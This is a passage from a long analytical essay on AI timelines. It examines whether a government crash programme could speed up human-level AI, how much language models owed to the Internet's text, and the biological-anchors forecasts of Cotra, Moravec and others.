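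### Is AI on the runway now?

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field is ready. The last column applies them to late 2026.

| Sign | What it would look like | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of tasks that together would produce human-level AI | No agreed list |
| Production function | Estimates of how results improve with compute, data and other inputs | Good for some measures of performance, but not for human-level AI itself |
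| Capital | Progress depends on equipment as well as rare talent | Yes |
| Parallel approaches | Several possible ways round each obstacle | Partly; the leading laboratories use similar methods |
| Fast feedback | Researchers can test ideas quickly | Yes for code and mathematics, but large training runs take months |
| Behaviour of insiders | Well-informed organisations suddenly seek and spend far more | Yes |

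The most striking change is in spending. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and that training GPT-3 cost about $12 million. They estimated that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost about $80 billion a year and thought private companies could not afford it. Five companies now plan to spend ten times that in 2026, though much of the money is for serving customers rather than research. Judged today, this sign would support the opposite conclusion.

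Government statements are weaker evidence. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called for a "Manhattan Project 2" to secure American leadership in AI, but the slogan also covers a revival of nuclear power. In October 2025, forecasters answering Anthony's (2020) question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* expected one to begin around November 2027.

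Levin and Maas acknowledge that insiders can also be wrong, and describe Strategic Computing as a case in which DARPA wrongly thought it was on the runway. The programme would have passed several of their tests in 1983. It had a plan that divided machine intelligence into connected sub-problems, several competing computer designs, and a government willing to pay. But it had no measured relationship between computing power and intelligence. AI developers now have such measurements for many tasks, which is a better reason than the size of their budgets to think that today's spending is different.

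If AI is on the runway, companies are already moving quickly to build it, so a government has less to add. Levin and Maas envisaged a project that would cut a wait of more than ten years to between three and a half and eight years, while Berg and Ho's national project would reach its target about two years early.

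## Did human-level AI need a global communications network first?

If human-level AI had to wait for a global communications network, money spent on AI before such a network existed could have gained little time. People who say that AI needed the Internet may mean any of three things:

- AI is impossible without such a network.
- AI is possible without one, but would cost far more or take much longer.
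- The network is merely the route that developers took, and other routes were about as good.

A prerequisite is something the builders can't supply in time, so what counts as one depends on who is building. If builders can replace the network only by spending a great deal of money, then it is a prerequisite for a small laboratory but perhaps not for a government. No system yet clearly meets the definition of human-level AI, so the evidence comes from large language models, which have come closest.

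### The network as a mind

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the best-known early text on the subject, treats AI and large networks as separate routes to superhuman intelligence, so it does not make a network a prerequisite for AI. It lists four ways such intelligence might arise: AI, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought AI had to wait mainly for hardware as powerful as the brain. He cited a 1992 workshop where most participants expected hardware to reach that level in ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

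Vinge also thought the Internet might reach the goal first, because it already contained millions of intelligent agents, its human users. Such a mind would not be human-level AI as defined here, since people would be doing much of the thinking.

Other writers expected the network itself to become intelligent. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, compared the Web to human memory. Links that many people followed would grow stronger and unused ones would fade, as connections do in the brain. Small programs would travel along the links and combine what they found, in a process similar to thinking. In a small experiment, a web of randomly linked words became organized by meaning as users clicked through it.

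Goertzel came closer to calling the network a prerequisite in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, written around 1996. He argued that no single computer would soon be powerful enough for human-level intelligence, but that all the computers on the Web together were. Building one huge machine would not help, because it would soon be obsolete. If engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and finished in 1999, chips would by then be four times as fast, and 25,000 new ones could do the same work. The Web avoided this problem because people were always replacing the computers connected to it.

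Goertzel accepted that a single machine might be enough in the long term, so even for him the network was a way to reach human-level AI sooner. Developers eventually used single machines, or at least single sites. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on one cluster of chips joined by very fast local connections. The chips must exchange results constantly during training, which millions of home computers on telephone lines could not have done.

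Heylighen and Bollen's most useful prediction, made in passing, was that people would soon put virtually all human knowledge on the Web. People did put a great deal of it there, and AI developers copied it.

### What the Internet supplied

The internet's clearest contribution is text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of writing. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected the pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. Reddit's users had therefore selected the pages without being paid. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that an extended version of the collection contained 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words.

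GPT-3 needed much more. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists its sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

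More than four-fifths of the text GPT-3 was trained on came from web pages, and the books it was trained on also came from collections on the Internet. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a later, cleaned collection from Common Crawl with about 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as were used to train GPT-3. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reports that Books3, which Meta used for its LLaMA model, contained around 200,000 books from pirate websites, most of them less than twenty years old.

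Programmers shared code on the Internet, and models learned from that too. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that code made up about 63 per cent of the data for GPT-3.5. The estimate is based on the model's list of tokens, which OpenAI may have chosen using a different mixture of text than it used for training.

The Internet also supplied images for training computer vision systems. ImageNet, a collection that researchers used to advance computer vision in the 2010s, holds about 14 million photographs, mostly from the Web. Its makers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each photograph showed. Without a network, they could have hired students, but finding and paying enough of them would have been slow.

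Researchers also shared papers and programs online, so useful methods reached other researchers within days. In 2024, a loose group of enthusiasts on the Internet developed Muon, one of the newer training methods.

The network's effect on AI funding is harder to measure. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon made their money from online advertising and shopping, and they now pay for many of the data centres that train AI. But video games contributed at least as much to the development of the chips. Nvidia first developed its graphics processors for games, and people were buying games and personal computers before most homes had an Internet connection.

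### Was it the data or the design?

Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that the Internet did more than the transformer to make scaling possible. Scaling is the steady improvement of models as developers add compute and data. In his view, developers could have trained some other design on the same text if nobody had invented the transformer, but the transformer would have had far too little to learn from without the Internet.

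Jack Morris made a related argument the same year in a piece that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He linked each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data. Deep neural networks learned from ImageNet, and transformers from the text of the Web. Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. He argued that the ideas behind all four existed in the 1990s or earlier. He also described a group that spent about a year adjusting a non-transformer language model until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

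Morris's list gives weaker support than it first appears to for the claim that AI needed the Internet. Only ImageNet and the Web's text were new sources of data that a network made available. Compilers and people willing to rate answers existed long before the Web, so a lack of either can't have held up chatbots and reasoning models. The missing piece was a model good enough to learn from them.

The design also seems to have mattered a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network used for language before 2017. In small experiments, the LSTM needed 8 times as much compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend holds up to the scale of 2023, the early transformer is about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. That equals about four years of growth in compute, at a fourfold increase each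 year. But the figure of 350 extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), several thousand times fewer than GPT-3. Researchers might also have found something better than the LSTM during those four years. Even so, Lu's claim that another design would have worked is more plausible if it allows for a delay of several years.

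An experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, seems to support Lu and Morris. It combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text datasets from the same years, and measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Beren (2025) had reached a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, based on experience in the field.

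But this experiment can't show whether AI needed the Internet. Every design in it was already a transformer and nearly all the text came from the Web, so it measures how much developers gained by choosing better web pages. The models were also very small. Small models benefit most from careful text selection, while many design improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

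*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) probably gives the best account of why scaling began when it did. Large-scale data, ways of dividing the work among many chips, reliable training systems and methods for choosing a model's settings all had to become good enough, and improvement was smooth only once none of them was holding it back. On this view all of them were needed, so whether scaling could have begun earlier depends on which came last and whether money could have brought it sooner.

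### Could AI have learned without the Web?

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of fourteen. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 2,000 times as many. Since a learner can reach human level with so much less language, a global communications network can't be necessary for every possible AI. But this is little help to a builder who doesn't know how children learn from so little. The Web's text made up for that ignorance, because even very inefficient learning methods work if they have enough data.

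Some game-playing programs need no human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from the rules. This works because the rules determine who has won, but there is no comparable rule for judging whether an essay is sensible or a business plan is sound.

Developers have used part of this approach to train reasoning models in mathematics and programming. The models attempt many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this training. But the leading models first learned from huge amounts of human writing, and a model that couldn't already understand a problem would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from.

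Synthetic data, text that AI systems write for training other AI systems, also comes indirectly from the Web, because the models that write it were trained on web text. These methods therefore show that AI progress can continue after web text runs short, but not that it could have started without it. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI had reached "peak data" because "there's only one internet", as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). Models have improved a great deal since then.

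The most direct evidence about a world without the Web comes from models trained only on old print. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model on web pages, with the same design and compute. The web model did better on average, but the two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the gap.

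In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from before 1914, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tested it alongside talkie and two models trained on modern text. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on easy and hard school science questions, and on choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

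| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easy science | Hard science | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | Web, to 2017 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | modern, to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie, trained only on old print, does slightly better than GPT-2, though it is eight times as large. Qwen3-4B, a recent Chinese model, performs far better than both. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1990s project could also have used text printed in the sixty years after 1930, if it got permission.

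The old text falls furthest short in programming. Given a hundred attempts at each problem and some examples to copy, the models trained on pre-1931 text solved only very simple problems, typically with one line of code or a small change to an example. This is unsurprising, since nobody wrote computer programs in 1930. A project in the 1990s could have bought code from software companies, but it would have had much less than programmers have since put online.

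These models don't perfectly simulate a world without the Web. Some modern text got through the filters, so talkie knows that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. Levine and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude models to teach it to hold a conversation. Neither problem explains much of its performance on the tests above, because most of its training text is old and the tests used the version from before the conversation training. The experiments are strong evidence that language models can be built without the Web's text.

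### Stored text and live connections

Even where AI did depend on the Internet, it mostly depended on what people had already put there. OpenAI took GPT-3's Common Crawl text from 41 monthly archives covering 2016 to 2019, and filtered it from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Someone could have mailed that disk to a laboratory with no outside connection, and the training would have gone the same way.

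A live connection is useful for other reasons. With one, a company can sell its model to millions of people, learn from how they use it and pay for the next one, and the model can look up recent facts. People can also use the connection to organise the work, as in Yudkowsky's plan for a worldwide industry of volunteers and companies. These advantages matter to a business, but a government could do without most of them, just as the Manhattan Project didn't need customers.

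So AI needed a very large store of human writing in digital form. A global network was an excellent way to create one because people wrote and uploaded the material for their own reasons, so nobody had to pay for it. A contributor to Edge's *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?* (2010) compared Internet users to worker ants, each dragging in small pieces of data without pay.

### A 1990s crash programme without the Web

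If a government had known in 1997 how to build a model like GPT-3, it could have paid typists to copy the training text from paper. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words. At 50 words a minute, typing that much would have taken 70 million hours, or five years for 7,000 typists. At $10 an hour, it would have cost $700 million, less than Strategic Computing cost over ten years.

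Scanning would be cheaper than typing but less accurate. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts copied by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. At today's rate of growth in compute, even the uncorrected errors would cause a delay of less than a year. Some text needed neither typing nor scanning, because newspapers and publishers already stored their recent work on computers.

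Getting enough computing power would have been much harder. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the totals below. The last column shows the cost of buying enough machines to finish in a year, if they all ran at full speed and worked together perfectly. It uses the $94 million machine that the US government had on order, twice as fast as the record holder.

| Model | FLOP needed | Time on the fastest computer of 1997 | Hardware to finish in a year |
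|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6 × 10^21 | 130 years | $6 billion |
| talkie | 2 × 10^22 | 430 years | $20 billion |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 6,700 years | $310 billion |

For a programme trying to build GPT-3 in 1997, the lack of the Web would have been one of the smaller problems, because the text would have cost a fraction of one per cent of the price of the computers. With Apollo's budget, the programme might have managed something like talkie, but not GPT-3, and talkie is far from human-level AI. The transformer had not been invented either. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM that year, but a language model based on it would have needed tens of times more compute than a transformer of the same quality.

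By 2020 the proportions had reversed. Training GPT-3 cost about $12 million, while typing out its text at the same wages would have cost about $700 million, nearly sixty times as much. Few companies would have spent that much on typing to find out whether a larger language model was a better one. OpenAI could try it because the text was free. The Internet's largest contribution may have been to make such experiments cheap enough to attempt before anyone knew they would work. A crash programme can pay for the text once earlier results give it a reason to, but cheap text made those results possible.

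### Chips as a stronger case

Chip manufacturing fits the definition of a prerequisite better than the network does. Typists could have replaced the Web within a few years at a known price, but nobody in 1997 could have bought the chips of 2020, because the factories, the machines inside them and much of the science behind those machines didn't exist. The supercomputer from the 1997 order gave about 32,000 operations per second for each dollar, and Nvidia's H100 gives about 22 billion, roughly 700,000 times as many. This ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, because the H100's arithmetic is less precise and its price covers only the chip.

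A government could have spent more on chip research, but customers in enormous markets were already paying chipmakers to improve as fast as they could. Engineers also design each generation of chips on computers built from earlier ones, so the steps have to come in order. Vinge worried in 1993 that hardware would stop improving because the design work would become too complex to automate. Hardware kept improving, but his worry shows that AI's builders depended on an industry they did not control.

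The network might still have been an indirect prerequisite, if chips would have improved much more slowly without demand from the Internet. This version of the claim is the hardest to test. Demand from business computing, games and the military would still have supported the chip industry, but probably not on the same scale, especially after 2000. However, Internet companies also employed many programmers and used many computers that could have worked on AI.

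Whether the network held AI back depends on when each requirement was ready. Common Crawl's archive begins in 2008, eleven years after the imagined programme. If computing power per dollar had doubled every twelve to eighteen months since 1997, the hardware for GPT-3 would have cost between $150 million and $2 billion in 2008. A government could have afforded that, and the text was available to download. The transformer, however, did not arrive until 2017, and GPT-3 followed in 2020.

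From about 2008, more effort could in principle have produced a model like GPT-3 up to twelve years sooner, if researchers had found a good enough design and someone had believed that scaling would work. Before then, the price of computing was a much tighter limit on what extra money could achieve than the lack of a network. People who argued in the 1990s that funding could bring AI sooner were wrong if they thought money alone could produce it within a few years, but the limits of the Internet at the time were not the main reason.

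## Can the difficulty be judged from brains, evolution and other inventions?

Nobody can yet measure how much work it takes to build human-level AI, because nobody has clearly done it. Some people have instead compared it with the human brain, the evolution that produced the brain, and inventions such as the aeroplane. Others have asked specialists how far their fields have come. Most of the arguments are about whether these comparisons are fair.

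### The brain's computing power

Moravec's budget scenarios assumed that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. He derived this figure from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how the retina detects edges and movement, which robot-vision programs also do. Moravec estimated that a program would need about 1,000 MIPS to match it, and multiplied that by 100,000 because the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume.

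Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, objected in the 1998 exchange between Moravec, Hanson and others that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. It is flat, very regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes, counting only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many in the brain as in the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. But this neuron count implies that the figure is too high, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure.

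A second calculation supports Sandberg's conclusion better. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the cortex needs 10^10 MIPS. Even this result depends on rounding, because his own figures of 30 billion cells and 100 cells per column give 3 × 10^8 columns, which would raise the answer ninefold.

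Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He accepted that the retina might be unusual but didn't know in which direction. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved to do more computing per cubic millimetre than the rest of the brain. Or the rest of the brain may have evolved better solutions because it doesn't have that constraint.

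The estimates in this exchange run from 10^6 to 10^10 MIPS, a ten-thousandfold range. If computing power doubles every year, it covers that range in about thirteen years, and a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. Moravec's hardware forecasts turned out well. In 1988 he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at that time, by 2010. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) recounts that they reached it in 2008. At the H100's price per operation, hardware that matches his later estimate of 10^14 now costs about $4,500.

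But he had also expected human-level AI by about 2010. A fast enough computer is no use without a program, and we can't tell much from the brain's speed about how hard that program is to write. Dan Clemmensen, whose rule Yudkowsky adopted in his Plan, made an extreme version of the hardware argument in 1998. He guessed that adding less than $6,000 of programmable chips to a desktop computer would give it the power of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, and for tasks other than chess too. If so, he thought, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" programming.

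Moravec was more cautious about the program in an essay on Edge. Programmers could imitate the brain in fine detail, which takes a great deal of computing, or write something more abstract that does the same job with less. More abstract programs have more possible designs, and good ones are harder to find. He wrote that devising the most efficient programs might be "superhumanly difficult", but that nobody knew. Measuring the brain therefore doesn't show whether the first successful program will need a lot of computing and little insight, or less computing and more insight.

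### Evolution and the genome

Moravec argued separately that the program could not be too hard to find. Evolution has no foresight, yet by his estimate it produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures. Engineers can plan ahead, and he thought they had already repeated much of evolution's progress about ten million times as fast. He concluded that a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough.

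Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that this argument doesn't account for an observer-selection effect. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a trillion. If the universe contains enough planets, there will be observers in either case, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Its success on Earth therefore doesn't show that success was likely. If the odds were one in a trillion, engineers who repeated Earth's evolutionary process would almost certainly fail.

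Shulman and Bostrom thought other evidence could support part of the argument despite this objection. People were bound to find that their own ancestors had become intelligent, but they could have found no other clever animals. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving abilities separately from humans, so the evolution of a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how likely the steps shared by all clever animals were, such as the evolution of the first neurons, or how likely the step to human language and science was, since it happened only once. It is also unsettled in probability theory whether one's own existence is evidence that observers are common. If it is, intelligence probably evolves easily and the objection largely fails.

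Even if evolution was bound to succeed, copying it might take an impractical amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount in 2020. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to about 10^41 FLOP, around 10^14 times the largest training run of 2026. Her assumed population also suggests that Moravec's count is far too low, since a single generation of 10^21 animals would be a thousand times his total for all of evolution.

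Cotra's figure doesn't account for the possibility that evolution got lucky. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, repeating it until it works would take about 10^53 FLOP. But engineers don't have to search as evolution did. Today's training methods calculate which way to adjust each parameter, while evolution had to wait for useful mutations and for animals to live or die. The evolutionary estimate is therefore at best a very high upper bound on the difficulty.

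The size of the human genome is more encouraging. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. An adult brain has at least 10^14 connections, more than 100,000 times as many as the genome has bytes. So the genome can't specify each connection and must instead encode an initial design and rules for growth and learning. If human-level AI can also learn most of what it needs, its initial design may be no longer than an ordinary large computer program.

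But a short design can still be very hard to find. Guessing a 16-byte encryption key, for example, could take 3 × 10^38 attempts. The size of the genome limits how much builders would have to write down, but most of the effort may go into discovering what to write.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra used such comparisons to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, in a long report announced in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She defines this as a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is close to that of human-level AI, but not quite the same. The central calculation has four steps.

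1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra allowed a comparable model ten times as many.
2. Neural networks use about ten operations per parameter for each step of their work, so the model would have about 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.
3. Extrapolating from earlier models, training would take about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.
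4. Trends in spending, chip prices and methods show when somebody could afford this.

Alexander illustrates the horizon with a slot machine, which shows its result in a second, and a new company, which may take ten years. Cotra had very little evidence about which of these human-level AI would more closely resemble, so she considered horizons from one second to about thirty years. Even with a one-second horizon, the formula implies 10^14 seconds of experience, or three million years. That is about 100,000 times what a person needs to grow up, because she assumed that the model would learn as inefficiently as the neural networks of 2020.

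Cotra also included direct comparisons with evolution and with a human lifetime. A brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. Her median estimate for this "lifetime anchor" is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A "genome anchor" assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

The table gives Cotra's median and weight for each comparison. The weights add up to 90 per cent, and the other 10 per cent covers the possibility that all the figures are much too low. The dates, which are not hers, show when compute would reach each figure if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, counting better methods as extra compute.

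| Comparison | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Reached at 2.5× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2031 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2044 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2054 | 2033 |
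| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2064 | 2037 |

The genome anchor takes more computation to train than the short-horizon network, although it has about a million times fewer parameters. A change to a genome can be judged only over a whole life, so each trial takes far longer.

The rate of 2.5 follows from Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. She expected spending on training to double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's national income. She also expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Her full model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision, and warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

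Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the inputs with what had happened. Cotra had been close on spending and on chip prices. She had left out the lengthening of training runs, a smaller mistake. But she had expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. Together with more compute, that made training about 10.7 times as effective each year. (Alexander puts the rate Cotra expected at 3.6 rather than 2.5, perhaps because she foresaw faster growth before 2025.)

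Cotra based her figure for methods mainly on one study. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test like AlexNet's but not at transformative AI. Alexander argues that she should have raised it, because by 2019 people had already found most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while many remained for the most advanced models. Cotra said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

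In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into a later model of the same kind, by Tom Davidson, and got a date of 2030. The table gives about the same date, with compute passing the medium-horizon figure in 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold a year. Faster growth also makes the difficulty matter less to the date. The estimates of the compute needed differ by a factor of 10^13, which separates the dates by 33 years at the slower rate and 13 years at the faster one. The later dates at the faster rate are not realistic, though, because spending could not keep growing that quickly for so long.

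By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, and Alexander no longer considers the original plausible, though it is too early to prove it wrong. Her range was also too narrow, giving less than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI as early as the typical forecast of 2026. One reason is that she treated the rate of improvement in methods as a single number rather than a range, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out.

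Some later forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. In its forecasts of when AI will replace human programmers, the AI Futures Project estimates the compute needed from METR's time horizons, which measure what existing models can do. This ties the forecasts to real performance, but the dates still shift. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

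### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had forecast AI beyond human level for 2020, argued in 2021 that no such calculation can determine the date. He said the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Available hardware can be plotted on a graph, but for the other two, biology provides only one data point, which is the amount of computing that evolution's design uses. Engineers will build a different design that uses computing differently.

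He compared this with energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts. The analogy is only partly fair, because extra electricity does not in itself make a machine more capable, while extra training compute has made models more capable over many orders of magnitude. Computing power was therefore a more reasonable quantity to compare than energy, even if the exact amount a brain uses was not a reasonable benchmark.

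Yudkowsky's criticism of how Cotra treated new methods was stronger. If methods only halve the compute needed every two to three years, programmers using 2006 techniques should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. He didn't believe they could have. The estimated 350-fold advantage of early transformers over LSTMs is uncertain, but it also suggests much larger gains. He concluded that an estimate based on today's methods will predictably be too high, because people keep learning and will look for a way that needs less compute.

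Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra had described one expensive route to AI. If that route works and people can afford it by about 2050, AI should arrive by then, or sooner by some cheaper route. Cotra thought her model gave too low a chance of AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

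Events so far have fit this reading better than the median itself. They have also supported Yudkowsky's view that the date would come earlier than 2050, but not for the reason he emphasised. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the old calculations irrelevant, but AI improved mainly through larger training runs and better versions of existing methods, much as Cotra described, only faster. Yudkowsky gave no date of his own, so his argument could not have helped anyone plan for a particular decade.

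Even a loose upper limit on the computation needed for human-level AI is useful to a donor. If the limit is 10^35 FLOP, ordinary growth in computing would reach it within a few decades, so a donation is unlikely to go to a project that takes thousands of years. But the limit holds only if the method that uses that much computation would really work, and the brain's existence doesn't prove that it would.

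### Flight and fusion

Kokotajlo defended a simpler version of the brain comparison in 2021, using the history of flight. Birds are complicated, and in 1900 nobody fully understood how they steered or soared without flapping, so a sceptic could have concluded that flying machines were far away. Kokotajlo guessed that engine power per kilogram had mattered more than understanding how birds fly. He then had an assistant collect data on engines, which showed that people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. In his view, progress in engines determined the decade in which people first flew, and the Wright brothers' insight and experiments explain why they were the ones to do it.

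He argues that having plenty of the key resource makes the rest of the problem easier. A cruder aeroplane will fly if it has a much stronger engine. Similarly, AI researchers can make up for poor methods with a larger model and longer training, or use the extra compute to test more designs. Evolution would have made the brain intricate and efficient even if a simple, wasteful design worked nearly as well, so the brain's complexity is not much evidence that AI is hard.

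Engine data might have predicted when people would fly better than expert judgement did. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. But more power doesn't solve every problem. Kokotajlo sketched a simple craft that he claimed a strong enough engine would keep stable, and later admitted that it would not have been stable.

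Nuclear fusion seems to be a counterexample. The Sun shows that fusion works, and temperature and pressure are the obvious quantities to aim for. Experimental reactors have run hotter than the Sun's core for decades, but for most of that time none produced more energy than it took in. One reply is that the Sun was the wrong standard, because it produces very little power per cubic metre. A useful power station needs far more, so engineers could match the Sun's temperature and still be a long way from their goal.

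If this reply is right, fusion doesn't refute Kokotajlo's general point, but it shows how easily someone can choose the wrong quantity or the wrong target. In AI, for example, Moravec compared the speeds of computers and brains, and machines reached his 1988 figure long before AI was close to human level. A better comparison is with the total computation a brain does in a human lifetime, 10^24 operations. Training Google's PaLM language model took more than that in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the better comparison is easier to pick in hindsight, and no system that clearly meets the definition of human-level AI has yet followed.

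Flight may also have been unusually easy. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Kokotajlo considered flight only weak evidence and wanted a broader study of inventions with a counterpart in nature. Without such a study, supporters of either view can choose the example that suits them.

### Asking specialists how far they have come

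Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) relies on researchers' judgement rather than biology. He asked people who had worked in a branch of AI for about twenty years what share of the distance to human level that branch had covered in that time. He told them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they would not choose only the areas that had done well. His own answer, for methods based on probability, was 5 to 10 per cent, and colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He kept adding answers until 2017. The last column below assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

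| Field and specialist | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | none noticeable | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | none noticeable | 380 |
| Robotics (Jeff Legault, 2016) | 5% | faster in the last five years | 380 |
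| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

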